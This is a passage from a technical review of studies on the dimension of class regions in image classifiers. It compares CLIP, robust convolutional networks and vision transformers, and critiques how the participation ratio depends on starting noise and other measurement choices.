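The threshold of 0.6 is very strict. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague but accurate caption, such as "an image of a cat", while white noise scores about 0.25. Against long, detailed captions, noise scores only about 0.17.

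Salvatore and colleagues sampled these regions by gradient ascent from noise, as they did for ordinary classifiers. In the first experiment, the search could change only the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-sized image, which a fixed step then enlarged for the encoder. In the second, it could change all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image. The second experiment used ViT-B/32 as the encoder, a vision transformer that cuts such an image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The captions for these larger images described scenes from LSUN, a collection of photographs of places such as bedrooms, except for a control caption made of random letters.

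| Image size | Caption | PR of region | 2NN of region | PR of photographs | 2NN of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | "a photo of a cat" | 2,650 | At least 412 | 10 | 21 |
| 32 × 32 | "a photo of a truck" | 2,652 | At least 420 | 11 | 23 |
| 224 × 224 | Scenes | Above 135,000 | At least 3,450 | About 20 | About 45 |
| 224 × 224 | Random letters | No detectable difference from scenes | No detectable difference from scenes | None exist | None exist |

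The samples looked like noise whether the caption was "a photo of a bedroom" or gibberish. The dimension of a CLIP region therefore doesn't depend on whether its caption is meaningful. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that CLIP is about as misaligned with human perception as standard convolutional networks.

The control also fits a less interesting explanation, that a search needs to change a noise image only slightly to reach a cosine of 0.6. The samples would then be spread out in nearly the same way as the starting noise, whatever the caption. The PR at full size is slightly above the roughly 130,800 expected for a million images of pure noise, which suggests a larger sample or a somewhat different calculation. At CIFAR size, the PR is well below the 3,063 expected for noise, so the searches must have changed the spread of the images noticeably, possibly because each value has to change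 more when there are fewer values. Measuring how far the CLIP searches moved the images would help to test this, but the study gives such distances only for ordinary classifiers.

CLIP's PR of 2,650 does not show that its regions have a lower dimension than those of the standard WideResNet-28-10, whose PR is 3,060, because the two kinds of region are defined differently. A 90% class region contains many photographs that a standard network classifies correctly, whereas the CLIP region for "a photo of a cat" probably contains almost no photographs of cats, since their cosine with the caption is about 0.3. Two 90% class regions can never overlap, but an image could in principle belong to the CLIP regions for both "cat" and "truck" if the two caption vectors are no more than about 106 degrees apart. A fairer comparison would convert CLIP's cosines for the ten CIFAR-10 captions into probabilities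 and apply the usual 90% threshold.

Measuring two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet image encoder and one with a transformer, would also be a good test of architecture. OpenAI trained both kinds on the same captioned images and for the same matching task.

### The robust ImageNet networks by architecture

The 13 ImageNet networks in the survey include both convolutional networks and transformers. The one standard network, a ResNet-50, is convolutional. The robust networks come from seven papers. At least two of these trained transformers (*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* and *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*), and at least one trained convolutional networks (*Robust Principles*). Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained both.

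Salvatore and colleagues do not report results separately for each family, so the downward trend in PR could hold in both families, only one, or neither. For example, if the transformers in the sample had both higher robust accuracy and lower PR than the convolutional networks, the combined trend would slope downwards even if PR did not change with robustness within either family.

The sample would be a weak test even if the networks were sorted by family. With twelve robust networks, at least one family has only a handful, and the networks differ in size and training method as well as in robustness. The survey also has no fragile transformer as a baseline, so it can compare robust transformers only with each other. CLIP comes closest to a fragile transformer, and its PR is similarly high, but its region is defined differently. Adding a standard vision transformer, trained on ImageNet without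 a defence, would fill the gap with little extra work.

The two families overlap. ConvNeXt, one of the architectures Singh and colleagues used, is a convolutional network, but much of its design comes from transformers. In their best transformers, a small stack of convolutions replaces the step that cuts the image into patches.

Their results also suggest that the ranking of the two families depends on the attack. The modified ConvNeXt was the most robust to the kind of attack used in training, in which the attacker could change each pixel value by up to a fixed limit. The modified transformer generalised best to attacks limited in other ways, such as by total straight-line distance. The survey uses robust accuracy under the first kind of attack, but the geometric argument of Salvatore and colleagues concerns straight-line distance. A comparison between architectures should therefore include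 both kinds of attack.

### Robustness under matched training

Researchers have compared the robustness of convolutional networks and transformers more carefully than the dimension of their class regions. Early studies concluded that transformers were much more robust, but Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, pointed out that these studies had compared networks that differed in size and training. A typical comparison used a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights and a transformer with about 86 million.

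Bai and colleagues instead compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs and obtained accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8% on unaltered images. Under a very weak attack, which could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, DeiT-S did slightly better, at 22.1% against 17.8%. At the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, both fell to 0%.

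The researchers then trained both architectures adversarially. The ResNet-50 was clearly less robust at first, but the gap disappeared when they changed its activation function, the function a network applies to each layer's output. They replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with GELU, the smooth function that transformers normally use.

| Adversarially trained network | Activation function | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
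|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% |

This removes the transformer's apparent advantage, but the training was not identical. Adversarial training of the ResNet-50 collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with its strong data augmentation. The ResNet's recipe lowered the accuracy of DeiT-S on unaltered images to 59.9%. DeiT-S also reached only about 4% robustness in a first attempt, which improved when Bai and colleagues introduced the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs. Because each architecture needed its own settings, training can only be held approximately fixed when comparing these two families.

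Attacks that paste textured patches onto an image gave a similar result. With up to 10% of the image covered, the normally trained DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Training the ResNet-50 with two of the transformer's augmentation methods raised its accuracy under this attack to 52.4%.

The transformer kept its lead on unusual images that nobody had designed to fool a particular network. With each architecture's default training, DeiT-S was ahead by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A (difficult natural photographs), 9.9 on ImageNet-C (corrupted images) and 4.7 on images with altered textures. Bai and colleagues attribute most of this lead to self-attention rather than training, based on further experiments. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputes that explanation and identifies several other features of the transformer design that also help.

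### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later work supports the main findings of Bai and colleagues. Mondal and Jagtap conclude in their February 2026 review, *In Transformer We Trust?*, that vision transformers often handle natural corruptions better than convolutional networks but are as vulnerable to adversarial attack. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites one 2024 method that made transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but describes the comparisons so far as largely empirical, with little analysis of how attention affects adversarial training.

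Transformers usually need large datasets, so a comparison on CIFAR-10 alone may favour convolutional networks regardless of the shape of their class regions. *SORA* (2026) tested fast adversarial training, which uses attacks that are quick to compute, on CIFAR-10 and two other small datasets. A small vision transformer was generally less accurate than ResNet-type networks but less prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden failure in which a network resists the attacks used in training but not stronger ones.

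Two networks with the same robust accuracy can also fail in different ways. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked four convolutional networks and three transformers, all normally trained, on CIFAR-10. All seven fell to 0% robust accuracy. They then filtered the attacked images, keeping only broad patterns at first and gradually restoring finer detail.

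When only broad patterns remained in the images, the convolutional networks were almost as accurate on attacked images as on the originals. Their accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% as some detail returned, then fell to zero once the finest detail was back. The transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on the originals when only broad patterns remained. The attacks on convolutional networks therefore worked mainly through medium and fine detail, and those on transformers mainly through broad and medium patterns.

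The nearest wrong-class regions to a photograph seem to lie in different directions in convolutional networks than in transformers. The PR does not measure this difference, because a region that extends mostly along fine detail can have the same PR as one that extends mostly along broad patterns.

Research on transferred attacks supports the same conclusion. Mondal and Jagtap describe experiments in which images computed to fool a convolutional network often failed to fool a transformer, and vice versa. An image in one network's wrong-class region was therefore often outside the other's. An ensemble of the two kinds of network was harder to fool for an attacker who could see only its outputs. Such an ensemble might also lower the dimension of the class regions more than the ResNet20 ensembles of Fort and colleagues did, if the regions of the two architectures overlap less than those of two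 ResNets.

### Testing for an effect of architecture

None of these studies measures the effective dimension of class regions in a convolutional network and a transformer with comparable training, so they provide no evidence on whether architecture itself changes the dimension. Balasubramanian and colleagues studied how high-confidence regions connect in a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S, but did not measure the regions' effective dimension.

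The models released by Bai and colleagues would be a good starting point. The normally trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S have almost the same size and accuracy, but DeiT-S does better on corrupted images. If the relationship between dimension and corruption robustness reported in 2022 holds across architectures, DeiT-S should have a lower d* than ResNet-50.

Measuring the PR of the adversarially trained networks would test the 2026 relationship. The ResNet-50 with GELU and DeiT-S have the same robust accuracy to within 0.01 percentage points, so their class regions should have a similar PR. The ResNet-50 with ReLU is about nine points less robust and should have a higher one. The confidence threshold would need care, because these networks are only about 67% accurate on unaltered images and may rarely reach the 80% confidence that Salvatore and colleagues required on ImageNet. If the two equally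 robust networks had very different PRs at several thresholds, the PR could not be used to compare robustness across the two architectures, even if it tracked robustness well within each.

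## Other measures of learned geometry as predictors

Researchers have proposed many other quantities that might predict how a trained network performs on new data or under attack. Some describe the shape of class regions without estimating their dimension, and others describe the responses of a hidden layer. None of the studies below measured class-region dimension on the same networks, so nobody can yet say which quantity predicts best. The studies also differ in how strictly they tested their predictors.

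### What a good test requires

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of this kind in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and tested 40 measures. They varied network depth, width, learning rate, batch size, optimiser, dropout and weight decay. They trained each network until its loss reached a fixed threshold, so all the networks fitted their training data about equally well.

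The comparison uses Kendall's rank correlation, which depends on how often, across all pairs of networks, the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalisation gap. The correlation is 1 if this holds for every pair, −1 if it holds for none, and about 0 if the measure and the gap are unrelated.

A measure can score well simply by tracking one training choice. Jiang and colleagues imagine a measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth and guesses at random when two networks are equally deep. Its rank correlation with the gap would be 0.362 in their experiments, because depth affects generalisation. They therefore also compute the correlation $\psi_i$ only among networks that differ in a single training choice i, and average it over the n choices:

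$$\Psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi_i.$$

The imaginary depth measure scores only 0.11 on this stricter test.

Jiang and colleagues warn against varying only one or two training choices, such as width, because these may change both the measure and the generalisation gap even if the two are not otherwise linked. They also warn against shuffling different shares of the labels, which produces networks unlike those people normally train. Fort and colleagues did both. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks that differ in many ways at once, but that is too few to vary one difference while holding the others fixed.

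One could instead add the measure to the training loss as a penalty and see whether the network improves. According to Jiang and colleagues, a negative result would be hard to interpret, because the penalty might make training harder, or ordinary training might already keep the measure low. If penalising the dimension of a network's class regions did not improve robustness, that result could also have several causes.

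Many measures did badly in the 2019 comparison, and several based on the size of the weights tended to predict the wrong direction. The best ones were based on sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. But averages can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction in at least one experimental setting.

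Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures are also fragile, meaning that they respond to training details that hardly affect performance. One of their examples is the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along all routes through a network. They trained a ResNet-50 on small images of clothing, with training sets of different sizes. With one optimiser, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not fall steadily. A tenfold lower learning rate brought it back above 100,000. These changes of optimiser and learning rate barely affected the test error.

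In an example of the opposite failure, Zhang and Louis found that one of the most trusted measures had nearly the same value for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the networks' error rates differed clearly. They propose checking how any new measure responds to training settings, to further training after the network has fitted its data, and to harder or mislabelled data. The cutting-plane dimension d* responds to shuffled labels, and it would be useful to check it across optimisers and learning rates too.

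Current studies follow similar principles. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) fixes the dataset, architecture and training algorithm, varies the other settings, and keeps only networks with a low training loss. It then pools networks from different sources to test whether the pattern holds across them. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) adapts a benchmark of more than 40 measures to corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Some measures that correlate weakly with the generalisation gap on clean images are more informative about the gap on corrupted ones, so a measure that predicts one outcome needs to be tested separately on every other outcome.

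### Counting regions between training images

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, count how many separate regions a network creates between its training images. They pick two random training images $x_1$ and $x_2$ and look at the straight line between them:

$$\{\alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2 : 0 \le \alpha \le 1\}.$$

Two points on the line belong to the same region if the network predicts the same class for both and for every point between them. The number of regions is therefore one more than the number of times the predicted class changes along the line. If the prediction goes from "cat" to "frog" to "cat" to "truck", the line has four regions. The region count of the network is the average of this number over many random pairs.

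If a network has fitted all its training labels, a line between two training images crosses at least one region when the images share a class and at least two when they don't. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9. The ResNet18 networks that Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.26, about 1.4 above that minimum.

The region count depends only on predicted classes. Doubling the weights in one layer and halving them in the next can change weight-based measures without changing the network's function or its region count. Multiplying all the raw scores by 2 also leaves the region count unchanged, but it can change d* because it changes the network's confidence.

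Li and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 (ResNet18, EfficientNetB0 and SENet18), each with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Networks with fewer regions had a smaller generalisation gap. The correlation was 0.98 within each architecture and 0.93 when they pooled all three. They repeated the experiment with nine architectures in total:

| Test | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
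|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lines | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, lines | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, lines | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, slices of two to five dimensions | 0.84 | 0.99 |

These correlations are impressive, but the test is less strict than that of Jiang and colleagues. The three learning rates cover a hundredfold range, and higher rates lowered both the region count and the gap, so the learning rate alone might also have correlated well with the gap. Correlations among networks with the same learning rate would show whether the region count predicts anything beyond the learning rate. The networks also generalised poorly. The average gap for ResNet18 was 31.6 percentage points, whereas the ResNet20 of Fort and colleagues misclassified fewer than 10% of test images.

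The relationship did not hold early in training. After 20 of 200 epochs the correlation for ResNet18 was −0.53, so networks with more regions tended to have a smaller gap. The correlation became positive by epoch 60 and reached 0.98 at epoch 100. Between epochs 20 and 100 the average count hardly changed, from 3.14 to 3.25, while the average gap rose from 11.2 to 30.4 points. A region count is therefore useful only for comparing similar networks at the same stage of training, and the same is true of d*.

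Data augmentation raises a similar problem. Training on randomly cropped and mirrored images reduced the number of regions, but it reduced the gap by more than the region count alone would predict. The correlation remained high among augmented networks, but an augmented network and an ordinary one with the same region count can have quite different gaps.

### Why a higher learning rate gives fewer regions

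Li and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects the learning rate to the region count in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The proof has three steps.

1. Along a straight line, the input to each neuron changes at a constant rate, so a neuron can switch on or off at most once. A neuron that is inactive at both ends is inactive all the way along. Between switches the network's output is a straight line, which can cross the boundary between two classes at most once. The number of regions is therefore at most the number of neurons active at one end, plus the number active at the other, plus 2.
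2. Each active neuron adds to the sharpness of the training loss. If $A_i$ is the number of neurons active on training image i, N is the number of training images, and every image has a length of at least r, then the sharpness is at least $\frac{r^2}{N^2}\sum_i A_i$.
3. In many experiments, gradient descent with learning rate η settles where the sharpness is about 2/η. Li and colleagues assume that this happens here.

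Together, steps 2 and 3 limit the average number of active neurons, and step 1 turns this into a limit on the average region count R:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \le O\!\left(\frac{N}{r^2\,\eta}\right).$$

Doubling the learning rate halves this limit. The limit is very loose because it grows in proportion to the number of training images. Li and colleagues note that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, such as when N images lie along a line with alternating labels. The theorem helps explain why high learning rates produce fewer regions in the experiments, but it does not prove that fewer regions lead to better generalisation.

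### Region counts and class-region dimension

Fort and colleagues suggest that networks trained on few images have class regions in separate pieces, and that more data joins these pieces. If so, networks that generalise better should have both fewer regions and a lower d*. Li and colleagues' results fit this idea, although they varied training settings rather than the amount of data.

The fit is loose, because pieces that look separate on a line may join up elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which, under certain conditions, each class forms a single connected region in the full input space. The two methods also examine different parts of that space. The line between two training images contains only blends of those images, whereas the slices of Fort and colleagues run in random directions and can go far from any photograph. Measuring both quantities on the 27 ResNet18 networks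 would show whether d* adds anything to the region count.

Li and colleagues did not test adversarial robustness, and a region count is not well suited to predicting it. A line with only two regions may cross the boundary halfway between the images or right next to one of them. The distance from an image to the nearest boundary would be more useful, but they note that computing it exactly is NP-complete and even approximating it is hard.

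### How far a class region extends

Balasubramanian and colleagues study how far a network's confidence in one class extends across the input space. Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image from another class, such as a Scottish terrier, while the network remains confident that it sees a goose. At each step, let Δ be the difference between the target and the current image x, and let g be the gradient of the loss for the source class. The algorithm then does the following:

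1. It removes from Δ the part that lies along g, because moving in that direction would change the confidence.
2. It moves the image a fraction η of the way along what remains.
3. It adds a small correction that raises the confidence, to make up for any loss caused by the curvature of the region.
4. It stops if the confidence has fallen too far below that of the source image.

Without the correction, one step is

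$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\left(\Delta - \frac{g\cdot\Delta}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right).$$

This algorithm moves at right angles to the gradient to keep the prediction the same, whereas an adversarial attack follows the gradient to change the prediction as fast as possible.

For a normally trained ResNet-50, the final image looks almost exactly like the terrier, but the network still classifies it as a goose with high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each and found that the network usually stays confident along the straight line from the source to the final image, with an average confidence of 0.96. They call this structure star-like because the region has a straight arm from the source photograph towards every target they tried.

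Someone who looked only at ordinary adversarial examples might conclude that class regions consist of isolated pieces. If an attack changes a goose photograph so that the network classifies it as a terrier, the network's confidence in "terrier" typically drops to nearly zero somewhere on the straight line between that image and a real terrier photograph.

A line has no width, so the researchers also looked at triangles whose corners are the source photograph and two final images for different targets. They measured the network's confidence at 66 evenly spaced points in each triangle and calculated the share of points where it was no more than 0.1 below the confidence on the source image. The last column of the table gives the root-mean-square difference per colour value between the final image and the target photograph.

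| Network | Training | Confidence on source image | Average confidence in triangle | Share of triangle within 0.1 of source confidence | Difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.029 |
| DeiT-S | Normal | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.011 |
| DeiT-S | Adversarial | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.046 |

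The robust ResNet-50 stays confident over a much larger part of the triangles than the normal one. Its average confidence inside the triangles is also higher in absolute terms, so the lower confidence of robust networks does not explain the difference. This result fits poorly with the idea that robust networks have smaller class regions. The transformer DeiT-S shows the opposite pattern at a tolerance of 0.1, but at 0.3 its robust version has the slightly larger share (0.76 against 0.73).

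The ResNet result is compatible with the lower participation ratio (PR) that Salvatore and colleagues found in robust networks. The PR of an ImageNet class region depends on its spread in 150,528 directions, while a triangle covers only two, which lead from one photograph towards others. Adversarial training could make a region narrower in most directions and wider in these few. Salvatore and colleagues found little alignment between the regions of robust networks and the directions in which photographs vary, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But their finding may not apply to the ResNet result, because their samples began as noise, whereas Level Set Traversal begins at a photograph.

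The last column agrees better with the usual picture of robustness. A change of 4/255 to every colour value has a root mean square of 0.016. The normal ResNet-50's "goose" region comes closer than that to photographs of other classes, whereas the algorithm's final images for the robust ResNet-50 are nearly twice that distance away. In both architectures, adversarial training roughly quadrupled the distance. A class region can therefore become wider between photographs while moving further from photographs of other classes, and this distance matters more for robustness than the width.

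Four networks are too few to show whether either quantity predicts robustness in general. The two robust networks also come from different research groups with different training methods, so the contrast between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S may have causes other than architecture.

### Object manifolds inside the network

Many studies measure dimension in a hidden layer instead of in the input space. If the last hidden layer has 512 neurons, each image produces a list of 512 numbers. The lists for all natural examples of one class form a cloud called an object manifold. An object manifold contains only the network's responses to real examples, whereas a class region may consist mostly of inputs that look like noise. Researchers often use the same formula, the PR, for both, but the object manifold can be compact while the class region is enormous.

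Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, describe object manifolds by how easily a linear classifier can separate them. They project the manifolds onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions and find out when separation starts to fail. The fewer dimensions the manifolds need, the higher their capacity. For manifolds with effective dimension M and radius R, measured relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, the capacity is approximately

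$$\frac{1 + R^{-2}}{M}.$$

When the manifold dimension M is 10, halving the radius from 1 to 0.5 raises the capacity from 0.2 to 0.5, and halving M doubles the capacity. M is closely related to the Gaussian width that Fort and colleagues use, but it gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. The formula suggests that lower-dimensional object manifolds should help a network tell its own classes apart.

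### Hidden-layer dimension and accuracy

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, examined 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families, with accuracies between 58.1% and 85.8%. Yadav calculated the participation ratio (PR) of the last hidden layer's responses to 2,000 images pooled across all classes, so it measures the spread of the whole dataset rather than of a single object manifold. Networks with a higher PR were more accurate, with a correlation on ImageNet of 0.50, or 0.67 after controlling for the number of weights. The study's headline correlation of 0.75 comes from running the same networks on CIFAR-10 images.

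The correlation had the opposite sign in other experiments. Among eight language models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, those with lower PR tended to be more accurate (correlation −0.96).

The number of classes may explain the reversal, although Yadav attributes it to how the models are trained. If a network maps K classes to tight, equally spaced clusters, the PR is K − 1. This ideal value is 1 for two classes, and the language models' PRs ranged from 1.27 for the most accurate to 4.43 for the least accurate. For ten classes the ideal is 9. Eleven image classifiers that Yadav trained on CIFAR-10 had PRs between 1.9 and 4.2, and the more accurate ones tended to have higher PRs. The best PR would then depend on the task, so neither a higher nor a lower PR would be better in general.

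Yadav also tried to show that the dimension affects accuracy. Adding noise to the last hidden layer raised the PR and lowered accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94 between the two changes. But noise can cause errors regardless of its effect on the PR. In a ResNet18, the strongest noise raised the PR from about 10 to about 229 but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Reducing the PR slightly, by keeping only the 16 most important of 512 directions, left accuracy almost unchanged. In these experiments, accuracy did not depend much on the PR itself.

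### Predicting performance on new kinds of data

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight decays, optimisers and random starting weights. The networks had similar accuracy, above 99% on the training set and between 88% and 95% on the test set. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise CIFAR-100 or ImageNet classes.

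Networks whose object manifolds had a higher dimension on CIFAR-10 usually did better on the new classes. So did those with a higher "utility", a measure of how efficiently a network compresses the differences between images of the same class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a weak and inconsistent predictor. Chou and colleagues suggest that a network with strongly compressed manifolds has specialised too much in its training classes and lost information needed for other tasks. They add that the relationship holds only among well-trained networks, because untrained ones have very high-dimensional manifolds but generalise poorly.

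Chou and colleagues next applied the result to 20 ImageNet architectures for which PyTorch offers an older set of weights and a newer set that is always more accurate on ImageNet. For each architecture, they predicted that the weights with the higher dimension and utility would do better on nine other datasets, and they made no prediction if the two measures disagreed. They were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights that were more accurate on ImageNet was right only 37% of the time. The 37% figure seems to cover all 20 architectures, and on the same 126 comparisons it would be about 32%.

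In the results that Chou and colleagues list, the predictions were right in 80 of 99 comparisons (81%) for convolutional networks but only 12 of 27 (44%) for the three vision transformers. Three transformers are a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that a geometric predictor that works for one family will work for the other.

The measure also failed to predict performance on corrupted images. When the classes stayed the same and only the image quality changed, accuracy on clean images was the best predictor. This makes it more likely that clean accuracy explains part of the 2022 result on CIFAR-10-C.

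### Hidden-layer geometry under attack

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) measured how attacks change object manifolds in ImageNet networks. It combined each manifold's radius $R$ and dimension $M$ into a width, $R\sqrt{M}$. As attacks grew stronger, the manifolds widened fastest in a standard ResNet-50 and slowest in an adversarially trained one. Networks that add random noise to an early layer, in imitation of biological neurons, came in between. In this comparison, width ranks the networks as one would expect.

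The ranking does not hold for single images. Dapello and colleagues made 50 attacked copies of each of 100 images and followed each cloud of copies through the layers. The clouds stayed about the same size in the adversarially trained network but grew in both the standard network and the noisy networks, even though the noisy networks are more robust than the standard one. The noisy networks seem to gain their robustness because their responses to a clean image vary so much that they overlap with the responses to weakly attacked copies. Two defences can thus produce robustness through different geometry, and a measure that predicts robustness for one may fail to predict it for the other.

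Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, reported a case in which ranking defences by accuracy and by geometry gives opposite orders. They trained 48 small networks on MNIST digits, 45 with one of three kinds of attack and three without. For each network they measured how far an attack moves an image's representation in the last hidden layer, relative to the typical distance between two clean images.

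One group of networks was trained on an attack that divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only one pixel has to change by the full limit. This group lost the least accuracy of the three defended groups under that attack, but its representations moved the furthest across all the attacks and at the three highest attack strengths. Networks trained on FGSM, an attack that changes every pixel by the full limit, had the most stable representations.

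Much of the disagreement comes from the unequal difficulty of the attacks. At the same nominal strength, undefended networks lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM but only 5.5 under the other attack, so a network trained and tested on the weaker attack looks more robust than it is. When every network faced the strongest FGSM attack, accuracy and geometry agreed:

| Training | Loss of accuracy under FGSM | Relative movement of representations |
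|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |
| Attack scaled by largest gradient entry | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| No attacks | 85.6 points | 0.414 |

Training on the weaker attack achieved more than half of FGSM training's reduction in movement, but only about a quarter of its improvement in accuracy. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that researchers should report both movement and accuracy. Their networks are tiny, their attacks take a single step, and they measured movement in a three-dimensional summary of the hidden layer, so the result may not carry over to larger image classifiers. But it illustrates why Salvatore and colleagues needed a common set of strong attacks to compare networks with different defences.

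### The dimension of the data

Researchers can also estimate the dimension of the training images themselves, without using a network. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, studied seven medical and four natural image datasets with six convolutional architectures. Within each image type, networks usually had higher test loss on datasets whose images had a higher estimated dimension.

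The explanation starts from the distance between a new image and the most similar training image. If N training images cover a set of dimension m, this distance shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/m}$. The test loss then has an upper bound of roughly

$$\text{loss} \lesssim C\,K\,N^{-1/m},$$

where C is a constant and K is the label sharpness, which is high if very similar images can have different labels. Halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many images when m = 10, and about a million times as many when m = 20.

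Konz and Mazurowski tested label sharpness, instead of dimension, as a predictor of vulnerability to adversarial attacks. In medical images, a small tumour can change the correct label while most of the picture stays the same, so label sharpness is typically about 2.5 times as high as in natural images. Networks trained on datasets with sharper labels were more vulnerable to attacks, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.77 depending on the architecture and attack strength. Konz and Mazurowski acknowledge that other differences between medical and natural images could contribute.

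Konz and Mazurowski derive that the dimension of the data should be an approximate upper limit on the dimension of the last hidden layer's responses, and this usually held in their experiments. No such limit applies to class regions, which contain many inputs that look nothing like the data. The CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared all classify the same photographs, so neither the dimension of the data nor its label sharpness can explain why the networks' robust accuracy varies so widely.

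## What the measured dimension depends on, and why the studies disagree

The measured dimension of a class region depends on both the network and the measurement method. The starting images, the confidence threshold and the limits on pixel values can all change the result, and the 2022 and 2026 studies differ in all three. The starting images matter especially for the participation ratio (PR) in the 2026 study, because Salvatore and colleagues calculated it from searches that all began with random noise.

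### What the starting noise contributes

If each of the 3,072 values in a noise image is uniform between 0 and 1, the images vary equally in every direction, with a variance of 1/12. A large set of them has a PR of 3,072, the maximum, before any search begins. Suppose that each search then moves its image, and that these displacements have a total variance V, divided equally among m directions and unrelated to the starting noise. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the PR of the final images is

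$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\frac{D}{12}+V\right)^2}{\frac{D}{144}+\frac{V}{6}+\frac{V^2}{m}}.$$

For V = 1 and m = 10, the PR is about 3,058. The displacements vary in only ten directions, but they hardly affect the PR because V is small compared with the starting noise's total variance of 256. For V = 600 in the same ten directions, the PR is about 20. Two networks could therefore move the images in the same directions and have PRs of about 3,058 and 20 because the second needs a much larger change to become confident.

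The standard CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 survey resembles the first case. Its class regions have a PR of about 3,060, and searches for the highest-dimensional regions ended very close to where they began. Pure noise would give almost the same PR, so we learn little about the network from that figure. The short distances are more informative, because they show that a tiny change to almost any noise image can make the network highly confident in a chosen class.

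Salvatore and colleagues tested the predictions that lower dimension goes with greater robustness and with greater distance from random images. These two predictions are not independent. Adversarial training makes a network respond less to small changes, so a search that starts from noise has to go farther before the network becomes confident. A longer search can lower the PR, because the variance of the displacements then outweighs that of the starting noise. The weaker response of robust networks could therefore produce both correlations.

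The PR falls only if the searches for a class move their images by different displacements, and these displacements vary mostly in a limited number of directions. If every search moved its image by the same displacement, the PR would stay at 3,072, however long that displacement was.

The formula also becomes unrealistic for long searches. A set of images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a total variance of at most 768, but the formula gives 856 for noise plus displacements with V = 600. A search that goes this far must remove some of the starting noise as well as add something new. The low PRs of the most robust networks are therefore better evidence of where the searches end than the high PR of the standard network is.

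The sample-size checks by Salvatore and colleagues make sampling error an unlikely explanation for the trend. The checks cannot detect an effect of the starting images, because every sample came from a search that began with noise.

Amin (2026), in *Structure is in the zoom*, describes a similar problem in neuroscience. Researchers measure how the PR of brain activity grows as they include more data. The growth exponent can depend on how they add the data, though they often treat it as a property of the brain. For one recording of 11,311 neurons in mouse visual cortex, Amin obtained an exponent of 0.25 by adding random stimuli, 0.30 with directions of movement added in order, and 0.35 with neighbouring neurons.

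Amin recommends reporting each exponent with a "floor", the exponent for random subsets of the same sizes. The equivalent for class regions would be to report the PR of the starting images with that of the final images. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the two PRs would be almost identical.

A statistical correction would not solve the problem. Chun and colleagues extend their PR estimator to remove the bias due to noise in the data, but the noise in these samples is not measurement error, because the network does assign the noisy images to the class.

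### Starting from other images

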